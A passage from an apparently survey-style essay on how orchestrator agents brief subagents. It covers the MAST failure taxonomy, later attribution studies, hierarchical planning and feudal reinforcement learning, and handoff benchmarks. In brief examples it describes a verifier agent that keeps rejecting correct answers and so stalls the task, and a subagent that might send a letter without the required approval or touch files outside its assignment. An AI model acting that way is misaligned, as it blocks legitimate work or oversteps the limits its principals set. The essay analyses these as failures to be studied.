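Letting agents see one another's work doesn't reliably prevent duplication either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared a log of attempts and a set of notes while improving the same software. One submitted a change, and two minutes later the other submitted its own version, which got exactly the same score. The second agent then posted a note claiming its next direction so that others would avoid it, but the two still duplicated each other's next improvement. The note could help only if the other agent happened to reread the shared notes. These agents had no orchestrator to assign the work in advance.

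Some orchestrators do assign work well. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator translating mathematics into a form a computer can check gave three to five subagents separate groups of files without being told to. The paper doesn't report how consistently it did this. Files also have clearer boundaries than a topic such as the semiconductor shortage.

### The MAST failure taxonomy

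*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the most detailed early attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems. The figures below come from the October 2025 version and may not match those quoted elsewhere, because earlier versions give different shares.

The researchers built the taxonomy in three stages:

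1. Six experts read 150 records of runs from five systems and named the failures they found, without a list prepared in advance.
2. Three of the annotators independently labelled five records at a time and revised the definitions where they disagreed. After three rounds their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
3. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 runs from seven systems. On a sample that people had also labelled, it found 77 per cent of the failures they had found, and 83 per cent of the failures it reported were correct.

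MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The last column of the table, which is not part of MAST, shows where the error would lie if the failure occurred between an orchestrator and a subagent.

| Failure mode | Share | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | *44.2%* | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Recipient of the instructions |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Recipient of the instructions |
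| Repeating completed steps | 15.7% | Undecidable |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Neither: a loss of context |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Undecidable |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | *32.4%* | |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Neither: a loss of context |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Undecidable |
| Straying from the task | 7.4% | Undecidable |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | Brief, if the orchestrator withheld it |
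| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Recipient of the input |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% | The agent that acted |
| *Task verification* | *23.5%* | |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Neither: a fault in checking |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | Neither: a fault in checking |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% | Neither: a fault in checking |

The shares of the 14 modes add up to 100 per cent, so they must be shares of all the failures labelled, not of runs. Disobeying the task specification therefore made up 11.8 per cent of labelled failures. The share of runs in which it happened may differ, because a run can contain several failures. Cemri and colleagues found failures in successful runs too.

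The four undecidable modes make up 42.3 per cent of the labels. An agent may repeat a step because two briefs assigned it, or because it forgot that it had finished the step. It may fail to stop because the brief didn't define the end of the job, or because it ignored the definition. If a subagent receives an unclear brief and asks no questions, both agents are arguably at fault. Deciding any of these cases requires the text of the brief, which the label doesn't include.

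Even withholding information, the failure mode closest to omission, doesn't always come from an error in the brief. In the paper's example, a subagent that works with a phone app has the required username format but doesn't report it to its supervisor. The supervisor doesn't request it, and the logins keep failing. A better brief might not have helped, because the missing information had to come from the subagent.

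### Whether "specification" failures are bad briefs

People often read the first category as evidence that nearly half of all failures come from badly written instructions, and its name encourages that reading. The October 2025 version calls the category "system design issues", but one of its appendices still refers to "Specification" failures.

The definitions don't support that reading. An agent disobeys a specification when it receives a requirement and fails to meet it, so the error is the recipient's. But the orchestrator is also a recipient. If it drops "Use only the contract database" from a brief, it has failed to follow the manager's request, and an annotator who sees only the request and the finished letter could label this as disobeying the task specification. So the label can cover some bad briefs, but it doesn't distinguish them from good briefs that a subagent ignored.

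Many of the systems also gave an orchestrator little chance to write a bad brief. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies, developers wrote the roles and the order of work in advance. The mathematics system built with AG2 paired a student agent with an assistant. These three systems supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 runs. The other four, which have a central agent or some other hierarchy, supplied the remaining 285.

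Step repetition is the most common failure mode. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the underlying model, the annotating model found it in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 35 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Neither system relies on an orchestrator to decide how to divide the work, so most of this repetition probably comes from the workflow and the underlying model.

Cemri and colleagues offer some support for the common reading. They argue that poor role definitions, workflows and user prompts often lie behind disobedience, and they tested this by rewriting ChatDev's role prompts. Its success rate on programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. A larger change, which let the agents repeat the process until one of them was satisfied with the reviews, raised it to 40.6 per cent. There were only 32 tasks, so these gains amount to three and five more successes. The results suggest that instructions matter, but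 the study tested standing prompts written by developers, not briefs that a model wrote during the job.

In one of the paper's cases, however, a clearer request was not enough. ChatDev wrote a word game with a fixed list of words, and it still used a fixed list when the researchers explicitly asked for a game without one. An agent lost or ignored the requirement somewhere between the request and the code. Finding out where would take the kind of tracing that Srivastava and colleagues did for field names in AppSci-Bench.

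The frequencies are also dated, because few people would now choose the models used in most runs, which were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and small open models. CodeLlama, the weakest of them, repeated steps in nearly every run. The distinctions between failure modes are still useful.

### Studies from 2026 that separate delegation from other failures

Later studies try to identify which agent caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes 18 to 29 per cent of failures to orchestrators and planners. Their mistakes include dividing the task wrongly, choosing the wrong agent and coordinating badly, so bad briefs can account for only part of that share.

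*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and classified their failures by hand. In every system, the orchestrator was responsible for more failures than the executors. According to the paper, however, the orchestrator has to correct executors' mistakes, and failing to do so can count against it. Some failures attributed to the orchestrator may therefore have begun in a subagent's tool call.

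*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which holds the executor responsible if the plan was valid and the execution went wrong. This resembles comparing the brief with the request and then the work with the brief, but the orchestrator can write a faulty brief from a valid plan. For example, "One subagent counts B's late deliveries in both years" is a valid plan, but the orchestrator could leave the database rule out of the brief.

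Other taxonomies describe delegation failures without counting them. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found that agents in simulated office work repeatedly failed to delegate, delegated with too little information, or delegated at the wrong time. One agent delegated a quality check on a code branch before creating the branch. The check failed, and the agent didn't request it again once the branch existed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines the earlier step, in which a person delegates to an agent. It distinguishes plans that omit or reframe the user's goals from sound plans that the agent carries out badly.

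The best counts for current systems come from Li and colleagues, who ran Codex on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 5 and Kimi Code on K3. Two annotators compared each of the 1,062 runs that used subagents with a run of the same task that didn't, and their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa. The annotators found 804 failures in 650 runs. The next table shows the failures most closely related to how work was divided and briefed, along with the most common of the others.

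| Failure | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No agent assigned to part of the work | 16 | 2.0% |
| Incomplete brief | 23 | 2.9% |
| No agreement on how parts fit together | 5 | 0.6% |
| Handoff too large or missing information | 4 | 0.5% |
| Retry that passes on no earlier progress | 25 | 3.1% |
| Several agents writing to the same or related files | 213 | 26.5% |
| Too many subagents for the time or budget | 154 | 19.2% |
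| Subagents stopped before finishing | 128 | 15.9% |

The first five rows total 73 instances, or about 9 per cent. On these figures, poor briefs and missing assignments are a fairly small part of what goes wrong when coding agents work in parallel. Conflicting changes to files and poor use of time are far more common.

There are two reasons to think the 9 per cent is too low. First, some conflicts over files must begin with overlapping assignments, although others begin when a subagent changes files that nobody assigned to it, and the taxonomy records only the conflict, not the wording that led to it. Second, an incomplete brief often leaves no visible damage. In one run, the task required a package's descriptive data to be available to users, but the orchestrator didn't tell the responsible subagent. The subagent left that part unchanged, and the package still passed every test. The annotators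 found this omission by reading the run, but they could easily have missed others. The tasks also came with detailed specifications or existing programs to copy, so an orchestrator had more to pass on than the manager's 34 words provide, and more ways to recover what it forgot.

The retries are a clear case of a brief causing repeated work. Claude Code asked a subagent to design part of a program, and when the subagent stalled, it started another with the same brief. Each replacement reread the source and repeated the tests because the brief included nothing the previous subagent had learned. Time ran out after four such attempts, and the required program file did not exist. The repeated searches that Stojanovska and colleagues observed have a related cause, but in that case the orchestrator didn't know why the first attempt had failed.

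An orchestrator can also lose work after the subagents have returned it. *SwarmBench* used a model to grade how well orchestrators divided tasks, briefed subagents and combined the results. Orchestrators scored lowest on combining the results. Even if its briefs had no gaps, an orchestrator could therefore omit B's 2026 record from the comparison by leaving that report out of its summary.

Overlap is sometimes worth the extra work. In one run, Codex and one of its subagents independently built replacements for the same game program. Codex combined its own message handling with the subagent's map, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the version it built without subagents passed none. If the manager's letter could end a contract, she might well want two subagents to count A's late deliveries separately. The orchestrator would then have to treat the results as two counts of the same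 deliveries and compare them instead of adding them.

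## Comparison with hierarchical planning

An orchestrator can brief every subagent clearly, get a good report back from each, and still not have the comparison the manager asked for. Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models, in programs that plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones. Their formal systems give exact conditions under which completing the subtasks completes the original task. They also show how much someone has to specify before that guarantee is useful.

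### Tasks, methods and constraints

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions. Many early planners took a set of conditions to make true as their goal. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which dates from the 1970s, starts from tasks instead. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *UMCP*, gave it a precise definition and an algorithm that they could prove correct. They distinguish three kinds of task:

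- A **goal task** is a condition to make true, such as having a house.
- A **primitive task** is a single action that the agent can carry out directly, such as turning on a switch.
- A **compound task** is a piece of work that involves several other tasks, such as building a house.

Building a house is a compound task. It differs from having a house, which a person could also achieve by buying one. A round trip to New York is also a compound task, because the traveller ends up where she started and no final condition describes what she did.

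A method gives one way of accomplishing a goal task or a compound task. It consists of a task network, which is a list of smaller tasks with constraints on them. The planner works as follows:

1. It picks a task that is not primitive.
2. It chooses a method for that task and puts the method's task network in its place.
3. It looks for conflicts among the tasks and tries ways of resolving them.
4. It repeats these steps until only primitive tasks remain, then looks for an order that satisfies every constraint.

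If no order does, the planner has to go back and try another method.

Some constraints order two tasks (n ≺ n′), and others fix the value of a variable. The rest concern a condition l. The constraint (l, n) requires l to be true immediately before task n, (n, l) requires it immediately after n, and (n, l, n′) requires it from the end of n until just before n′ begins.

A precondition is a condition that must hold before an action can start. It becomes a goal task if the planner should bring it about, or a constraint if the planner should only check it. For example, a robot must clear anything on top of a toy block before moving it, so clearing the block is a goal task. Which block lies underneath is a constraint, because the planner only needs to check it.

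### The supplier request as a task network

The manager's request might look like this in HTN form, where d stands for a source of data and s for a supplier:

| Label | Task | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | Open source d | Primitive |
| n₂ | Compare the deliveries of A, B and C in 2025 and 2026, using d | Compound |
| n₃ | Prepare a letter to supplier s | Compound |
| n₄ | Return the draft to the manager | Primitive |

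| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n₁ ≺ n₂, n₂ ≺ n₃, n₃ ≺ n₄ | The tasks happen in this order |
| d = contract database | The comparison uses no other source |
| (worst(s), n₃) | Supplier s is the worst performer when work on the letter starts |
| (n₁, ¬sent, n₄) | The letter is unsent from the end of n₁ until just before n₄ |
| (n₄, ¬sent) | The letter is still unsent immediately after n₄ |

"Send nothing" takes two constraints because the interval in the first ends just before n₄ begins. Without the second, the plan could combine returning the draft with sending the letter. The condition worst(s) must be a constraint, not a goal task, because a planner with the goal of making s the worst performer could cancel some of s's deliveries.

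Suppose the planner has two methods for preparing a letter. One writes and sends the letter, and the other writes it and saves it as a draft. If the planner picks the method that sends, the letter is no longer unsent before n₄, which breaks a constraint, so the planner has to use the other method. The constraint applies even though whoever wrote the first method had never heard of the manager's rule.

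This works because the planner keeps every existing constraint when it replaces a task with its parts. It adjusts any constraint that mentions the old task to refer to the task's first or last part, and adds the method's own constraints. No constraint is lost, however many levels the plan has. An orchestrator has no equivalent step, so "Send nothing" reaches a brief only if the orchestrator writes it there.

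The constraint still applies only to the plan, so the formalism does not prevent the agent that carries it out from taking actions the plan does not contain.

### What the proof covers

Erol and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete: any plan it returns accomplishes the original task network, and if it reports failure, no plan exists. It may also never report anything, because no general procedure can always determine whether an HTN problem has a plan, as *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows.

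The proof of soundness rules out mistakes in combining methods, but it assumes that the methods themselves are right. Suppose someone writes a method for n₂ that looks up five of the six supplier-years and omits supplier B in 2026. The planner will produce a plan, the agent will carry out all five lookups, and the comparison will count as done, because the method defines one way of doing it.

A goal task offers some protection because its condition must be true at the end, whatever method the planner used. If the manager's request listed "a record exists for B in 2026" among its goals, a plan that ended without that record would fail. But someone would first have to list the six records, and it is hard to see how to write a condition for a letter having the right tone.

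The same point can be put without reference to any particular planner. Write g₁ to gₘ for the conditions under which the m subtasks count as complete, C for the constraints and G for the overall goal. A decomposition is sound if:

g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₘ ∧ C ⇒ G

In words, the goal is met whenever every subtask is complete and every constraint holds. The three briefs that left out B's 2026 record fail this test because all three subagents can finish their work perfectly and obey both of the manager's constraints without giving her the comparison. Better subagents would not help unless they went beyond their briefs.

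A brief's completion condition usually can't be written as a formula. Neither "Compare the late-delivery rates" nor "worst performer" has an exact one. A reader can judge whether completing the briefs would fulfil the request, but a program can't derive this from their text.

### When an abstract plan cannot be completed

A sound decomposition may still be impossible to carry out. Many planners first solve a simplified problem that ignores some preconditions, which gives an abstract plan, and then refine that plan by adding the actions needed to satisfy those preconditions. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, asked when this is safe. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if every abstract plan can be refined into a detailed solution whenever the problem has one. A planner can then commit to an abstract plan without having to revise it later.

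Suppose the orchestrator's outline is to rank the suppliers by total days of delay and then draft the letter. A subagent opens the contract database and finds that supplier C's records show which deliveries were late but not by how much. It can't complete the outline from the permitted source, although it could rank the suppliers by late-delivery rate. The property fails because a detailed solution exists but the chosen outline doesn't lead to it.

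A planner responds by backtracking: it abandons the outline and tries another. A subagent told to add up C's days of delay can't do this, because it doesn't control the choice of measure. The orchestrator can backtrack only if the subagent reports the problem, but the subagent may instead try to complete the brief anyway, by estimating the delays or looking for them in old emails.

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1992), Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. When most of the abstract plans in their experiments could not be refined, planning with a hierarchy sometimes took more work than planning without one.

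They explain this with a model in which each plan can be refined to the next level with probability p, and each has B possible refinements. If p is 1, the property holds and no search is wasted. Otherwise, the planner sometimes enters a part of the search that leads nowhere, and it has to exhaust that part before leaving. For each plan there that can be refined, the planner must check all B refinements, so each plan adds an average of pB plans to check at the next level.

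If B is 10 and p is 0.05, the average is half a plan at the next level, and dead ends die out quickly. If p is 0.5, the average is five plans at the next level, 25 at the one after and 125 at the one after that. As p gets close to 1, the planner rarely enters a dead end. Search is therefore hardest for intermediate values of p, where many outlines look workable for several levels and then fail.

An orchestrator rarely searches like this, because each attempt requires subagents to do real work. If it sticks to one outline and p is 0.8, its chance of getting through three levels of refinement is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody appears to have estimated p for briefs.

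Bacchus and Yang also found that a hierarchy typically performs better if refinement becomes more likely to succeed at lower levels, because the planner is then less likely to fail after nearly finishing a plan. For the supplier job, this would favour checking whether the database records the length of each delay before three subagents start counting.

Bacchus and Yang's syntactic test can establish in advance that the property holds for some hierarchies, using the written preconditions of each action. A brief doesn't list preconditions, so the orchestrator usually detects that its outline won't work only when a subagent gets stuck.

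### Options and their subgoals

In HTN planning, people write the methods. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that it receives after each action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this to courses of action that take many steps, which they call options. An option has three parts:

- the initiation set I, which contains the states in which the option may start;
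- the policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- the termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. An option can also end without success. For example, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger could stop if the charger goes out of sight, because the policy was not meant for that situation.

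Briefs often lack an equivalent of an option's termination condition. "Write a letter to the worst performer" makes it fairly clear when the subagent has succeeded, but not when it should give up, for instance if it finds that the supplier's contract runs until 2029. Sutton and colleagues also show that letting a higher level interrupt an option when continuing no longer looks best can do better than following the original plan.

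Sutton and colleagues train an option by giving it a subgoal. Each state in which the option may end has a value g, and the option learns to maximise the ordinary reward it collects along the way plus the value of its final state. In one experiment, a program had to learn to reach particular doorways in a building of four rooms. It moved at random, all ordinary rewards were zero and there was no overall goal. The estimated values for the doorways still reliably approached the correct ones. A lower level can evidently become good at its subgoal without any higher goal. Sutton and colleagues take the subgoals as given, but deciding what they should be is most of an orchestrator's problem.

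### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) separates the levels more sharply. In its hierarchy of managers, each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager and rewards or punishes it.

Under **reward hiding**, a sub-manager earns reward for doing what its manager ordered, even if this doesn't serve the manager's own goal. If it disobeys, it earns nothing, even if the manager's goal is met. Under **information hiding**, a sub-manager has no information about the task its manager received from above, and the higher levels have no information about how the lower levels carry out their orders.

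Options and reward hiding give different results when a subtask has side effects. Suppose finishing the supplier letter is worth 1 and sending it without approval reduces ordinary reward by 5. With no discount for delay, an option that finishes the letter and sends it scores −4, while one that finishes and saves it scores 1, so the option learns not to send it. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager ordered only to finish the letter scores 1 in both cases, so the manager would have to include the prohibition in the order.

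Dayan and Hinton tested their feudal system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, and the managers below it for successively smaller quarters. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. The feudal system was slower than ordinary learning at first, but later it found the goal in fewer steps. When the goal moved, the system was again slow to start and then faster, because the lower levels had learned to get around the maze in general. Dayan and Hinton advise some caution about these results because they made little effort to tune either system.

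Reward hiding is useful in the maze because it lets low-level managers learn to carry out orders while the high-level managers are still giving bad ones. The bad orders don't last, because a manager that fails its own superior is punished and learns to give different ones. This learning takes hundreds of rounds, but the letter to the supplier is sent only once, so if the orchestrator gives the wrong order, nothing corrects it before the supplier reads the letter.

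The comparison with briefs is imperfect because nobody rewards a subagent while it works, but a brief sets the standard of completion in much the same way. A subagent that returns an accurate table of late-delivery rates has done its job, even if the table leads the manager to send the letter to the wrong supplier. A subagent that returned no table, but warned that B's few late deliveries were each a month overdue, would have helped the manager despite failing its brief.

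A brief that omits the manager's purpose also hides information in Dayan and Hinton's sense. They acknowledge that a sub-manager that knew the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They hide the task anyway to limit how much each sub-manager has to learn. A sub-manager learns a separate value for every combination of location, order and action, so adding the order its manager received, which can take five values, could mean learning five times as many values. If every level knew everything, each sub-manager would face a problem as large as the whole task.

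That is a good reason to hide the higher goal from a program that learns a table, but a poor one for hiding it from a language model. The manager's purpose takes eight words to state, and a subagent can use it without learning a new set of values.

### Subgoals that displace the overall goal

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in language model agents that do know the overall goal. It says that goal drift occurs when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall one. In the paper's first example, an agent has to combine several facts to answer a question. The agent's first search identifies the actress it needs, but it runs three more searches on the same film before moving on.

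In the paper's other example, a verifier keeps rejecting correct answers from the searching agents. Its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt, and it puts that role ahead of finishing the task. An agent that checks the supplier letter could likewise send back every draft for one more source until after the January decision.

Both examples can occur even when the brief is sound. The verifier's instructions may accurately describe a verifier's job. Goal drift therefore differs from a change to the objective during a handoff, although the two can combine. For example, a verifier that was not given the deadline has no reason to weigh it against a remaining doubt.

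Shen and colleagues built a steering agent to counter this. It can read the overall goal and the record of the work so far. At each update, it quickly judges whether an intervention could change the outcome, and it reasons at length and writes one only if that seems likely. They trained it by resuming an earlier run from a given point, both with and without interventions, and comparing the results.

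On seven sets of questions, the trained steering agent raised a single agent's performance by 6.66 points while intervening about once per task. Intervening at the highest frequency raised the gain to 17.11 points. In a system of five agents with different roles, the trained version gained 5.34 points.

Without the training, the same model gained only 1.84 points with a single agent and made the five-agent system worse. Access to the overall goal was therefore not enough, because the supervisor also had to judge when to interfere. The main tests were search tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether steering would prevent an unapproved letter.

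### SharedPlans and joint commitment

In feudal learning, a lower level only has to obey the level above it. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) starts from the opposite idea, that agents who work together must be committed to the joint activity as well as to their own parts in it. Its SharedPlans model specifies what a group of agents must believe and intend to have a collaborative plan.

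Their main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They needn't know every detail of each other's dishes, but they have to avoid conflicts, such as needing the same pan at the same time. They both have to know how they are going to make the dessert. Their plans may be incomplete at first. For example, Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe.

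The next table lists the components of a collaborative plan and what each might mean for subagents working on the supplier request.

| Component of a SharedPlan | For the supplier subagents |
|---|---|
| Mutual belief about how to do the joint action, at least in part | Each knows how the six supplier-years are divided and what counts as late |
| Each agent's intention that the joint action be done | Each works towards a usable comparison and draft for the January decision |
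| Each agent's intention that the others succeed in their parts | Each reports whatever would help or hinder another subagent |
| Plans for the separate parts | Each has its own count to make or letter to write |

A typical brief covers only the last row. Suppose the subagent counting A's deliveries discovers that the database changed its definition of "late" halfway through 2026. It can complete its brief by adjusting its own figures. An agent committed to the others' success would also warn the subagents counting for B and C, whose figures will otherwise be wrong. An earlier version of SharedPlans did not account for this commitment to a partner's success, and Grosz and Kraus regard the omission as a defect they needed to repair.

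In the model, help doesn't have to be collaboration. It can also be contracted out, as when Kate hires someone to change her car's oil as part of a larger service, or the two of them hire someone to redo their floors. Counting one supplier's late deliveries seems close to the oil change. The letter is more like the dessert, because it depends on the comparison, the purpose and the manager's earlier remarks.

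Grosz and Kraus offer SharedPlans as a specification for designing agents, not as a full description of how people collaborate. Whether a language model has intentions in their sense is disputable, but a brief can ask for the corresponding behaviour either way. Subagents would also need a way to send each other messages, and time to read them. Grosz and Kraus argue that collaboration has to be designed into a system from the start, so a sentence about teamwork at the end of each brief would probably achieve little.

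### The case for language

The formal guarantees of hierarchical planning are not a reason for orchestrators to write task networks instead of briefs. The guarantees depend on a model of the task, which no firm would build for one letter. The model has to include every relevant kind of fact, every action with its effects, and at least one method for each compound task.

UMCP also assumes that the planner knows the initial state of the world and exactly what each action will do. To satisfy worst(s) in the network above, the planner would have to know which supplier was worst before planning, but that is what the manager wants to find out. A brief can tell a subagent to find out. It can also leave "worst" undefined until someone has looked at the records, and a subagent can recognise a problem, such as damaged goods, that nobody thought to define beforehand.

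A capable subagent may also be able to repair a poor decomposition. If its brief covers A and B in 2025 and it can see that the manager asked for both years, it can look up the missing year or point out the gap. Some formal planners can similarly add tasks not included in any method, which is known as task insertion. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that unrestricted task insertion makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether a plan exists.

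But a subagent can repair the division of work only if it knows what the work is for, which is the strongest reason to include the purpose in its brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, the subagent that came across the right novel still guessed the date of a film because it had only its brief to work from.

A subagent that is allowed to repair the steps should still follow the constraints. If it has information about the January decision, it might infer that the letter needs to go out this week, and send it. A planner with task insertion can't do this, because any task it adds must still satisfy the constraint ¬sent.

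Reserved actions are among the easiest parts of a request to check by machine, so a system can leave the comparison in ordinary language and enforce only the rule about sending. Re-anchoring in MasDrift similarly checked every tool call against one set of rules written from the user's request. An HTN planner likewise carries ¬sent unchanged to the lowest level.

Even so, a model wrote those rules from the user's words, and every later check depends on that translation. If the model had turned "Send nothing" into a rule about email alone, a subagent could have posted the letter on the supplier's web portal without breaking any rule the software checked.

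## Ways to write and check a brief

An orchestrator can easily copy the manager's short request word for word into every brief. It still has to decide what else to include, and someone has to notice if the rest of the brief contradicts that request. There are four chances to stop drift: while the orchestrator drafts the brief, before it sends it, when the subagent has questions, and when the result comes back.

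### Four ways to pass on a request

| Method | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the request | Nothing by itself, though it can fit the wording to the subagent's job | All four kinds of drift |
| Quote the constraints word for word | The force of "Send nothing" and "Use only the contract database" | The orchestrator may lose the years or the purpose, which don't look like constraints |
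| Attach the whole request | Every element, and the subagent can see which additions the manager didn't make | The brief may lack what she said earlier, and the subagent may attempt the whole job |
| Point to a shared file | The same text for every subagent at every level | The subagent may not open the file, or may open it too late |

Attaching the request gives the best protection for its length, but the orchestrator still sometimes needs to paraphrase. If the manager had typed "use the same source as last time", a subagent without the earlier conversation wouldn't know which source to use. If the orchestrator writes a shared file from its own paraphrase, any mistake in that paraphrase reaches every subagent.

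The software can deliver some text without relying on the orchestrator. Anthropic lets people who run Claude Code non-interactively append their own text to the system prompt of every subagent except a fork, including subagents started by other subagents. An instruction such as "Send nothing" would then reach the lowest level however many times the briefs were rewritten. The orchestrator in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* places shared notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, directly in a subagent's starting context as read-only background, so the subagent gets them without having to open them.

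Nobody appears to have compared all four methods on new briefs. The nearest experiments study takeovers, in which one model continues another's unfinished job. The job stays the same in a takeover, and the new model needs to know what its predecessor has decided and done. A subagent with a new brief has no earlier progress to repeat, but it depends on the brief to define its job. Takeover experiments can therefore show how well models use inherited text, but not how faithfully an orchestrator rewrites a request.

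*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to pass a model's history to its successor on programming and command-line tasks. The successor got the original task and either the full history in context or the location of a log file containing it. When a stronger model took over from the small Qwen3.8-27B, the log file gave higher accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. When Qwen took over from a stronger model, the full history did better in 8 of 12. A strong orchestrator with cheaper subagents looks more like the second case, so pointing them to a file may be a poor choice. Both methods included the original task, so the result is more about how to pass on the history than about the request itself.

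### What HSC-Bench found about inherited context

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six receiving models on HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 takeover tasks. Each model received either a recent transcript (the end of the earlier work, verbatim) or a structured state of the same length. GPT-4.1 wrote the structured state, which lists the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

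In 300 of the tasks, a coding agent had taken ten steps towards resolving a software issue, and the receiver had to name the relevant lines of code. The score, line-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the receiver names more of the relevant lines and fewer irrelevant ones. Structured state raised the score for all six models, by 0.114 to 0.162. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229. The gains were largest when the relevant file had appeared early in the work and was no longer in the recent transcript.

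The other 739 tasks were synthetic. They asked the receiver to continue a conversation, a series of tool calls or a progress report on some files, and scored each answer against 8 to 17 requirements. GPT-5.4 also tried three further kinds of context:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
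| Summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The prose summary did worst, even though it also condensed the whole history. The comparison was partly unfair, because the length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries and the writer of the structured state knew the field names that the file tasks required. On 429 tasks with neither problem, structured state still scored 3.0 points higher. This is reasonable evidence for separating facts, decisions and remaining work in a brief instead of combining them in a paragraph.

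The evidence that structured state works better than a recent transcript is weaker. When Li and colleagues selected the 739 tasks, they rejected candidates on which a short recent transcript already scored very well, which favours structured state. The gain in fully correct tasks became a loss for five of the six models when the scoring also required an order's status to match, though four of those losses could be due to chance. Kimi K2's average score fell with structured state even under the original scoring.

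Full history worked better than every shorter form, but 42 per cent of tasks still had at least one error. GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors when it was given the correct current state. Some improvement was inevitable because that condition nearly supplies the answers, but the gap suggests that a receiver can have the whole record and still misjudge what it now requires. An orchestrator that attaches the manager's request should also state plainly what this subagent has to do.

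### The costs of forwarding more

Attaching the manager's request costs almost nothing, but attaching the whole conversation costs more. A fork in Claude Code, which starts with the parent's conversation, is cheaper than its length suggests because its first request reuses text the software has already processed for the parent. Anthropic says this makes a fork cheaper than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context.

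The harm from irrelevant text is harder to estimate. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of passing on too much or too little context as "noisy over-sharing" and "harmful omission". In its system, the orchestrator specifies an instruction, a selected context, a set of tools and a model for each subagent. Keeping context separate from instructions makes it easier to see what the orchestrator chose to pass on, but it doesn't improve the choice, because the orchestrator still has to judge what is relevant.

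When an orchestrator briefs a subagent to review work, it should forward the manager's request but leave out its own conclusions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a reviewer with a fresh context because it won't inherit the main conversation's assumptions. If the orchestrator tells a subagent checking the comparison that supplier A is clearly the worst, the subagent may simply look for confirmation. The reviewer still needs the manager's request, because otherwise it can only check the work against the orchestrator's version of that request.

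A subagent that sees the whole request may try to do all of it. Suppose the request is to count three suppliers' deliveries and write a letter to the worst supplier. If three subagents each count one supplier's deliveries, each could also write a letter, without the other counts it needs to tell which supplier is worst. A sentence such as "Your part is supplier B; the rest of the request is background" should reduce this risk if the subagent follows it.

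### What developers advise

Current guidance on wording mostly concerns scope and output. Anthropic suggests "Explore how payments work" instead of "explore everything", and advises users to say what form the answer should take. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs its orchestrators to make every subagent prompt self-contained. It also tells them to resume a subagent that already has the relevant context where possible, so they don't have to explain the background again.

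The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists what a subagent's prompt should include: the exact question, which sources, tools and actions are permitted, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This checklist covers more than Anthropic's four-part brief, but it omits the purpose of the work and does not separate the user's words from the orchestrator's additions.

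Huang and colleagues, who built AM-Bench, advise users to state constraints first, including which changes need approval. They also distinguish a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change, since an agent asked to "deal with" a problem could deliver any of the three. They say they have not tested these recommendations, and the other guidance doesn't come with comparative tests either.

### A corrected brief for the supplier request

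As in the original example, the orchestrator gives the whole job to one subagent. It could write:

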